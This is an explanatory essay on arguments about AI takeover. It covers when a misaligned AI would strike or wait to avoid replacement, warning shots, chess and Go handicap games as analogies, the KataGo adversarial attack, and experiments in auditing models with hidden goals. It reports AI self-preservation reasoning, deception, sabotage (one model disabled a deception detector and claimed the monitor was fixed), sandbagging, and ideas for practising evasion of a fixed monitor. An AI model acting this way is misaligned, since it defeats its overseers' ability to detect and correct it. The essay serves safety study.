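Alexander objects to the sudden jump in ability. In the story, an invented technique turns one AI from safe to dangerous overnight. He thinks it more likely that many competing AIs would improve gradually over years, giving companies time to catch some of them misbehaving. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should either defend the jump or do without it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that its retelling drops features such as Sable's long-term memory, because more capable versions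 of existing technology might be dangerous enough. That answers the objection to invented technology, but it doesn't show that an AI would go from safe to dangerous quickly.

### Knowing who will win without knowing how

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a real AI would win. They compare their forecast to predicting the result of a chess game between a beginner and the program Stockfish. The beginner cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but she can predict that she will lose. SuperSummary quotes them as writing, "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call."

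A beginner can be fairly sure of losing to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play, because the program looks for the reply that most helps it win, whatever the beginner tries. But the forecast also depends on knowing that both sides start with the same pieces, that the rules never change, and that Stockfish has a long record of wins. In a conflict with an AI, people would start out in control of the armies and the power stations, and there is no record of earlier conflicts to consult.

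Intelligence may also bring less power than the comparison suggests. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a hundred thousand people needed several years to build the atomic bomb, and that the brilliance of the mathematician John von Neumann did not make the work quick. She argues that people get most of their power from knowledge and tools that others have built up, and that society might not give an AI the same access. But she also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating, so she doesn't regard this as a reason to expect humans to stay ahead.

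Kraus adds that Sable could have failed at any of its obstacles. If it had one attempt at each of five obstacles, with a 50 per cent chance of success each time, it would pass all five about 3 per cent of the time. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. If Sable had four independent methods for each obstacle, each with a 50 per cent chance of working, it would pass all five about 72 per cent of the time, assuming nobody noticed the failed attempts. If the first failure exposed Sable, its chance would fall back to 3 per cent. The claim that the outcome is easy to forecast therefore depends heavily on how well people monitor for failed attempts.

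### When an AI would stop waiting

An AI that waits for better odds risks losing its chance. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists ways this could happen. Training might alter the AI's goal by accident, or its developers might change the goal on purpose or abandon the model for a better one. The essay suggests that the AI would weigh these risks against how quickly its chances of success were improving.

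As a simple illustration, suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it acts now and would have a 50 per cent chance in the next period. If *r* is the risk that its developers replace it in the meantime, its chance of winning by waiting is (1 − *r*) × 50 per cent.

| Risk of replacement | Worth of waiting | Worth of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 30% | Wait |
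| 40% | 30% | 30% | No difference |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | Act now |

The AI should wait as long as *r*, the risk of replacement, is below 1 − (chance of winning now ÷ chance of winning later). If its chance is about to rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, it should wait unless the risk is above 90 per cent. If it already has a 90 per cent chance and expects that to rise to 95 per cent, it should act now if the risk is above about 5 per cent.

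A *warning shot* is a visible but survivable incident that shows people a danger before it becomes irreversible. In this model, warning shots are likely when an AI's odds of winning are still poor and it expects its developers to replace it before those odds improve much. An AI that acted with a 30 per cent chance of success would have a 70 per cent chance of failing, and its failure would warn the survivors. Developers who replaced their models often would make such early attempts more likely. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* describes this as relatively good news, because an AI desperate to preserve itself would attack while its chances were poor.

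An AI facing replacement has less reason to hurry if its successor would have a similar goal, as in Bostrom's variant of the AI that accepts shutdown. Suppose the risk of replacement is 50 per cent, but a successor's victory would still give the AI 80 per cent of what it wants. Waiting is then worth 25 per cent plus 0.8 × 25 per cent, or 45 per cent, so the AI waits just as it would if the risk were 10 per cent. It would also have less reason to hurry if it could protect its goal during training. The essay expresses doubt that this would happen naturally and cites work suggesting that it would be extremely difficult to do deliberately, at least for the weakest AI capable of a takeover attempt.

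An AI might also choose not to attack at all. A commenter on the essay argues that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably first consider trading with people, seeking legal rights or arguing openly for its values. If cooperation guaranteed it 40 per cent of what it wanted, it would be foolish to gamble on a 30 per cent chance of getting everything.

The model also depends on the AI calculating well. Another commenter expects some of the first AIs capable of a takeover to break out early and others to wait even when waiting makes no sense for them. A third replies that any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably behave quite rationally. Overconfidence would also produce warning shots, because an AI that put its chances at 60 per cent when they were really 5 per cent would attack and almost certainly fail.

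### Whether people would get a warning and use it

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before any AI could kill everyone and a time after. Engineers can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. The semi-outsider reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, asks why there wouldn't also be a period in between, when an AI might win but might also lose. Even vastly stronger armies sometimes lose through bad luck, and human leaders often attack too soon.

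Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagree about how much the change of circumstances would matter. One observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so new conditions needn't make a tested method fail. Another replies that an AI able to win has a reason to turn on people that a weaker one mostly lacks, and that the earlier tests leave this reason out. Developers could also correct every failure they saw and still miss one that appeared only when an AI could really take over. They could not stage a convincing test of this, because a real chance of taking over is hard to fake.

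The alignment researcher in the discussion accepts that people may explain failures away. The researcher expects that if humanity did lose, it would have "had many shots and missed them all", meaning that people would have had evidence of the danger and failed to act on it.

That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, also on the book's website, they answer "Maybe" and argue that a superintelligence would not give warnings. Any warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used an AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a smarter one would have seen through him.

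Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn as much from a disaster as engineers in older fields do. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to details such as worn wiring and the pure oxygen in the cabin, and went on to land people on the moon. When a language model misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the fault in the same way, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. A disaster also does not guarantee a sensible response. Researchers still argue over whether a laboratory leak caused the COVID pandemic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, and governments did not.

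*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on LessWrong, similarly says it is plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. Kraus objects that saying humanity responds badly to shocks is a sweeping claim that would need a book of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. They described the response to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug, but they wrote that in August 2025, before the agent break-ins and pauses of 2026.

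### Goals that would not support a long wait

An AI that waited years until it could win would need a lasting goal that reached far into the future. Grace questions whether AIs will have such goals. She says economic pressure may favour systems that get things done, without favouring systems that want to control everything.

She contrasts a *utility maximiser*, which always takes the action that best serves a fixed set of preferences, with what she calls a *weak pseudo-agent*, which pushes towards some result in familiar conditions but doesn't search for new ways to achieve it. She imagines a robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but none of its rules would lead it to seize a power station to tidy more. Users might well prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to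 staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Some theorists expect an inconsistent AI to make itself more consistent over time. Grace replies that it could try and fail. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is muddled about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

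The scenario also depends on how far ahead the AI plans. An AI that cared only about this week's task would gain nothing from behaving well for ten years so that it could then seize power. Similarly, someone whose main aim is to win the timed chess game she is playing should not spend that time gathering resources to become a better player later. People often plan years ahead but seldom a century, so companies may have little reason to train AIs to plan that far ahead.

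Grace also suggests that an AI's values may end up close to human ones, since AI has learned other things, such as what faces look like, very accurately from examples. She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything. Bostrom's deceptive AI is an AI of this kind. Her argument gives some reason to think such AIs will be rare, but it doesn't reassure us about what one would do.

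Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with many preferences will want ever more resources if it can never fully satisfy even one of them. The semi-outsider reviewer answers that he or she could poison all the mosquitoes in the garden without a qualm, but doesn't because the spray would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. Competing goals restrain even someone with overwhelming power. But the mosquitoes are safe only because the reviewer happens to like butterflies and fireflies, and people would need an AI to care about something that it would damage by harming them.

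### Observations that would favour each view

A clean record would not settle the dispute, so developers would learn more by comparing how an AI behaves when it believes people are watching with how it behaves when it believes they are not. Consistent behaviour, even where misbehaviour would benefit the AI, would be evidence of safety. Bostrom's argument would gain support if models behaved better in tests mainly because they had become better at recognising tests.

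People who expect AIs to blunder early predict that failures will grow gradually more serious and will come from AIs that hide their aims badly. Their view would gain support if a remedy for one generation of AIs kept working on the next, including in situations the developers had not trained for. A sudden jump in ability like Sable's would count against it. So would finding, by some method other than watching its behaviour, that an AI with a spotless record had been hiding a goal.

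Grace says that if she is right, the world might be one where inconsistent AIs never make themselves more consistent, training never produces an agent by surprise, and most customers want tools that transform an input rather than systems that try to bring about an outcome. The market for agents has grown since 2022, which is some evidence against the last of these. This growth doesn't show that agents are maximisers, since an agent can finish a long task and then stop. The evidence against her would be much stronger if agents began gathering access or computing power that their tasks didn't need, and kept doing so from one task to the next.

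A falling failure rate on safety tests could mean that AIs are behaving better or that they are getting better at not being caught. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asks for models with failure rates near zero on tests for behaviour such as lying or deleting whole codebases, before companies build anything more capable. Another warns against making zero the target, because researchers would then count every fall in the rate as progress.

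## People against stronger machines at chess and Go

Even if people caught an AI hiding a goal, they would still have to counter it. Nobody has fought a superintelligence, but people have played many thousands of recorded games against chess and Go programs far stronger than themselves. These games give some idea of how large a head start makes up for a gap in skill, and whether the weaker side can win by finding a flaw in the stronger one. They do not test whether people would recognise a misaligned AI or agree to resist it, because a chess player already knows who the opponent is and has agreed to play.

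### What a gap in skill costs

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player can expect 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent of the points. With a gap of 800, the figure is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 per cent.

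VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report from January 2025, gives the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, a rating of 2,833. It puts Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing billions of games against itself, above 3,600. With a gap of 767 points, Carlsen could expect to score about 1.2 per cent of the points, equivalent to two or three draws and no wins in a hundred games. This figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs, but it quantifies the kind of forecast that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, in which the loser can foresee the result but not the moves.

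The formula assumes that both sides start with equal forces. If the weaker player has a head start worth *h* points, the gap shrinks to *d* − *h*. Against an opponent 800 points stronger, a head start worth 400 points raises the expected score from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and one worth 800 makes the game even.

### Games in which the machine gives up a piece

Chess players have long evened up games by giving *odds*, which means the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A queen is usually counted as worth nine pawns, a rook five and a knight three.

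In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat the ordinary version of Leela 7–3 in a mix of rapid and blitz (very fast) games in which Leela played without a knight, according to VnExpress. Leela's developers then trained special networks for playing at a disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one of these networks won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won only 3 of its 21 games against grandmasters in similar matches and lost 10.

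Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, has posted many of the later scores. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Nakamura drew the first match, which consisted of extremely short games in which Leela started without its queen. He then lost 14–2 at blitz when Leela started without a knight, and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook.

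Kaufman reported the January 2025 scores below in a forum discussion with Uri Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The rook results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the latest result comes from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| When | Human side | Leela plays without | Human's time per game | Score (human–Leela) |
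|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, three times US champion | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 0.5–8.5 |
| February to December 2025 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14.5–44.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 9–22 |
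| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Queen (the human gives up a knight) | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 20–14 |

A head start can let a player beat a much stronger one, but how large it must be depends on how much time the weaker player has to think. Benjamin, aged 60 and rated 2,473, won with an hour. Caruana is a far better player, but he managed one draw in nine games with three minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that a third grandmaster, Awonder Liang, played Leela at knight odds in a mix of blitz and rapid games. Rapid is slower than blitz but faster than the classical chess that Benjamin played. Liang drew four and lost six of his ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the other four. Leela needs only a second or two per move. Kaufman estimates from the rook games that the change from blitz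 to slow chess is worth about 600 Elo points to strong human players.

He thinks that at slow speeds, Leela is an even match for a player rated about 2,400 when it starts without a rook, and for one rated about 2,600 when it starts without a knight. If Leela's normal strength is 3,600, the rook is worth about 1,200 rating points. Without that handicap, a player rated 2,400 could expect to score one point in a thousand games. The rook's true value is probably lower, since Leela played these games at blitz speed on a single graphics card.

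### Humanity's extra rook

At the start of a conflict with a misaligned AI, people would hold nearly all the money, armies and power stations. The chess results suggest that an advantage like that could be decisive if people had time to think. A government that learned of the AI's plans months before they took effect would be in a position like Benjamin's, but its position would be more like Caruana's if the AI could carry them out in an afternoon.

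A player who is ahead still has to play well for a long time to win. In the Jerusalem rook games, everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent (a computer's measure of how close a player's moves came to the best ones), and some people lost with scores above 90. Leela kept the position complicated and won material back as people made small errors. In the March 2026 challenge, people who started with a queen against a knight needed more than 70 moves on average to win. Few governments could keep up a complicated policy for that long with so few mistakes.

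The same head start also helped human players less as the program improved. Ten months after Navara beat the ordinary version at knight odds, Caruana lost heavily at the same odds to a specially trained version. Caruana's games were all blitz, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the developers' own tests also show a large improvement. Some people are confident that humans could resist a misaligned AI because humans control the power stations today, but that control will probably help less against each new generation of AI.

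A chess game has no equivalent of humanity's eight billion people. AIs can have the advantage of numbers too, since one of Kaufman's computers played up to 12 of the Jerusalem games at once. Extra people also help less when everyone falls for the same tricks. Of the three grandmasters and nine international masters (the next title down) who tried the March 2026 challenge at its final time limit, only Xiong came out ahead. He said that many earlier games against Leela without its queen had helped him, which suggests that experience against weaker or more handicapped AIs could be worth more than extra people.

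*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that many people expect structural advantages to outweigh intelligence in a conflict, and recommends playing the chess program Leela to correct that expectation. The author won slightly more often than the published statistics predicted, and suspects that they overstate the program's strength.

### The flaw in KataGo

A weaker player may win even without a head start if the stronger one has a blind spot. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game where players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public.

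KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so both sides of each practice game improved together. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a copy of KataGo that never changed. The attacker could use this copy to predict KataGo's reply to each move it considered. At first the attacker played at random and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

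The first successful attack tricked KataGo into ending the game early by passing its turn. It worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. The researchers added a rule that blocked it completely, then trained a new attacker against the repaired program.

That attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo overestimates how safe such rings are, and typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

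Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily, because it plays Go badly and wins only against opponents with this blind spot. Elo ratings cannot capture these results, since amateurs lose to KataGo, KataGo loses to the attacker, and the attacker loses to amateurs. The Elo forecast that a player rated 800 points lower will score 1 per cent therefore fails if that player knows of such a flaw in the opponent.

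People can learn the attacker's method. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and in 2023 used the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have used the same method against several other Go programs.

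The attacking program, not Pelrine, discovered the flaw, after training that used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. The program could lose any number of games during training, and KataGo never learned from them.

People sometimes find weaknesses by hand. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a blog post by a chess player with the username ArnieChipmunk, describes beating the chess program Leela, which started without one of its knights, with an eighteenth-century opening that has a terrible reputation. He chose it because Leela follows ordinary opening theory even when it is missing a knight, which is risky in sharp positions. He too needed several attempts, even with the extra knight.

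### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and scored 0 out of 50 against a version released in May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of its games against that version running at a stronger setting.

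In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. One ran for nine rounds, and in each round an attacker looked for a new way to beat KataGo, which then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, in case the old design had caused the blind spot.

| Repair | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
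|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more positions added, version of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
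| Different network design | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on some of them did not reliably help it against others. A network of a different design had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never see positions that would expose its mistakes.

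The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more deeply, and the other attackers mostly won less often than the original had against the unrepaired program. Training against a known attack also took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much. But an attacker that could practise against the finished repair still found a way to win, usually with a small fraction of the computing power spent on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks might fix this weakness.

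### Who gets to practise on whom

The KataGo result is partly good news for people facing a more capable AI, because KataGo's great skill did not remove a weakness that an amateur could exploit. AI developers also have the access that Wang and colleagues needed, since they can freeze a model, run it as often as they like and train other programs to make it fail. They have a strong reason to do this before releasing a model, while it cannot learn from the attempts.

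But a misaligned AI could use the method too. If a company monitors its AI with a program that rarely changes, and the AI obtains a copy, it can practise evading the program in private. It could also practise on people. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Leela's odds version learned to exploit human mistakes by training with a model of typical human play. The essay suggests that Leela could do even better by studying one opponent's past games. Developers can retrain KataGo when they find a flaw, but they can't do the same for a human player.

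KataGo also did not change between games unless its developer updated it. An AI that noticed why it had lost might avoid repeating the mistake, or change its plans so that the weakness no longer mattered. Repeated attempts to repair KataGo failed, which suggests that this would not always be easy, even for a very capable system, but it would still be unwise to rely on the same trick twice.

Players at chess and Go can also lose and try again. Xiong had a losing record on his first day of the March 2026 challenge, and the program that attacked KataGo lost constantly at first. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of winning each game has about an 88 per cent chance of winning at least once in 20 games, if the games are independent, but only a 10 per cent chance if the first defeat is final. People might get several attempts against an AI that was still weak, but perhaps only one against an AI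 that could take over. The AI might also get only one attempt, if people responded to its failure by destroying every copy.

### Leaving the board

Both sides in a game must keep to the rules. Outside those rules, anyone in Kaufman's house could stop Leela by unplugging the computer, and its skill at chess would not help it. Sceptics of AI takeover can fairly say that people can now stop AI systems in the same way. But unplugging one computer would no longer be enough once an AI could keep copies of itself on other machines.

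Chess players can also see both armies from the start, and neither side can add extra pieces. A real AI might gather resources in secret and choose when the conflict began, so people could lose much of their head start before the conflict came into the open. But people could also add resources and change the rules, for example by passing a law that shut down the data centres the AI used.

A draw might be worth more to people resisting an AI than to a chess player. Participants in the March 2026 challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves when it was far behind. If people only needed to keep an AI contained, a long stalemate could count as success, but it would have to last while developers kept improving their AI systems.

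How much intelligence matters also depends on how complicated the contest is. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old who knew how to force a draw. Chess also becomes simpler as pieces leave the board. One commenter on the LessWrong essay, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela on the ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter exchanged pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that it was practical to check each one for danger. People could similarly try to limit the tools, accounts and machines an AI can use, but they would have to do so before it found others.

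## Experiments in finding a model's hidden goal

People will limit an AI's tools and accounts in time only if something makes them suspicious. An AI with a *hidden objective*, a goal that it pursues but does not disclose when asked, would give them little reason for suspicion. Since 2025, researchers have planted such goals in language models and asked other people to find them. These experiments test recognition under favourable conditions, because the models are no more capable than today's ordinary models and the investigators know that there may be a hidden goal.

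### How well people spot lies

Most people learn to detect deception by dealing with other people, and they are not very good at it. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths, which fits the study's finding that people tend to think whoever they are talking to is honest.

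A judgement this weak should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose one speaker in ten is lying. A judge with these success rates would accuse 47 per cent of the liars, but also 39 per cent of the honest speakers. Her accusations would be right about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if she accused speakers at random.

Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that police officers, judges and psychiatrists do no better than novices, and both groups score between 53 and 55 per cent. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people fail because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give off too few good ones. People do look for some doubtful signs, such as an impression of incompetence, which they strongly associate with lying. But there may be few better ones.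 *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of research have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying.

Someone reading a chatbot's replies has even less evidence, since there is no face to watch. But an investigator can ask an AI the same question a thousand times and may be able to examine its internal workings.

### A model that wanted high scores

Anthropic used an *auditing game* to test what investigators can do with such advantages. One team plants a hidden goal in a model, and other teams try to work out what it is. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described the game in a 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

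Developers often train a language model to produce answers that get high scores from a *reward model*, a second program that rates the answers. These scores are only a rough measure of what people want, and Anthropic's researchers based the hidden goal on this weakness. They gave a version of Claude the goal of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not its answers were what the user wanted. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that they taught it about 52 fictional biases that reward models might have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to keep the goal secret when anyone asked.

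Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from one that anyone can download. To give it its goal, they first trained it on invented documents that described the biases, then trained it further to favour answers that exploited all but five of them. The rebuilt model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general rather than just repeat a list of habits.

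In one sample conversation, the assistant explains photosynthesis, gives the efficiency of plants as both a percentage and odds, and recommends two documentaries. The user then asks why. Before the model was trained to keep its goal secret, it blamed biases in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, it said that odds were simply a helpful way to express a probability, an answer few users would have questioned.

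Four teams investigated the original model. Three could examine a sample of its training data and inspect its *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model behaves. The fourth had only API access, which let it send the model messages and read the replies. The first three teams found the goal, and the fourth failed despite what VentureBeat calls extensive efforts. Marks described such audits as taking human teams a few days. His colleague Evan Hubinger said that building the model had taken months.

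Researchers got some of their evidence by changing the model's role. It had learned to keep its goal secret when it spoke as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed the goal when they made it write the user's next message instead. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples in the original experiment. Asking the model to continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4 per cent. Even at the lower rate, 100 independent samples would have about a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one such disclosure. Researchers can keep trying because the model, unlike a human suspect, does not remember earlier attempts.

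Researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates that activity into features that people can try to interpret. They found features that became active when the model's computation involved its hidden goal, even when the question was innocent.

### Why the weights and training data mattered

Training a model not to confess changes its answers when someone asks about its goal. But the model must still know about the biases to exploit them, so traces of that knowledge may remain in its internal activity. In the rebuilt model, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active during habits that looked unrelated in conversation: quoting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending films and encouraging people to vote. The feature was also active when the model read the invented documents about biases.

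However, the feature did not directly reveal the goal. It also responded to chemistry terms and other technical writing, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether finding it would have led an auditing team to the goal. An investigator has to guess what such a feature means and then test the guess.

Searching the training data was more direct, because it contained descriptions of the biases. An investigator who had noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe could search the data for "chocolate" and find a document about reward models favouring it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up from July 2025, found that searching the training data by meaning and using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) were key to winning the game.

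The company that trains a model has its weights and training data. Customers usually have only their conversations with the model, like the team that failed, and so do outside auditors unless the company gives them more access. Even the company would find no document explaining a goal that had developed by accident.

### Later games

Investigators do best against a model that makes no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade an audit, and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the part that detected deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five models correctly within two hours.

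Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but left them out when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations that the agent had scored as most worrying. People could therefore miss an AI's misconduct even when their records contain a plain admission of it.

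AI investigators have also attempted the original game. Anthropic built an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it settled on an early guess and stopped considering others. When many copies worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. A second agent, which held many probing conversations, uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, though a person had to review its output. Anthropic used the original game both to develop and to test the first agent, so the 13 and 42 per cent success rates may overstate its ability.

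A single planted goal might also be unusually easy or hard to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) covered a broader range by creating 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, others quietly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous because a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe.

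With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, in which another AI wrote many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools for looking inside the models helped with some models, but less than varied prompting did. The investigator also misread good evidence. One model became steadily more excitable during a conversation, and the investigator was given summaries that described this, but it concluded that the model was flattering the user.

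The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest type, which had learned its behaviour from written descriptions, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and been trained more strongly not to confess.

Human auditors did worse still at recognising *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested a team of auditors on five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified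 one model correctly, whereas declaring all five honest would have got three right. They missed one of the sandbaggers and mistook all three honest models, which had odd but harmless habits, for sandbaggers.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could train the models further. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Their errors were false accusations, whereas people in ordinary conversation tend to be too trusting. Outside a game, a company that needlessly delayed several honest models might ignore the next warning.

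| Game | What the models hid | Investigators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, 2025 | The goal of getting high scores | Three human teams with weights and training data | All three found it |
| Original game, 2025 | The same goal | One human team with API access only | Did not find it |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | The same goal | AI agents | 13% alone, 42% combined |
| Taylor and colleagues, December 2025 | Ability, in two of five models | One human team | 1 of 5 models correct, then 2 of 5 |
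| Treutlein and colleagues, January 2026 | Nothing: three of five sabotaged openly | One researcher with an AI agent | 5 of 5 models correct |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, February 2026 | One of 14 behaviours | An AI agent | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool |

Three teams succeeded in 2025, but investigators since then have succeeded reliably only against models that were not trying to hide their goals. The results can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and scoring differ.

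### Models that recognise a test

An investigator who relies on a model's behaviour assumes that it acts the same way during the audit as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, undermines this assumption. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests, and that it told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

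A model that openly objects to a test gives its investigators a warning, but one of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues kept its suspicion in its private reasoning. In a staged scenario, an employee pressed it to release another AI model without authorisation. It reasoned privately that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, that the request might be a test, and that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only its conduct would have passed it, and good behaviour is weak evidence in the treacherous turn for the same reason. The model's trainers had taught it sabotage, so the case doesn't show that models develop such plans unprompted.

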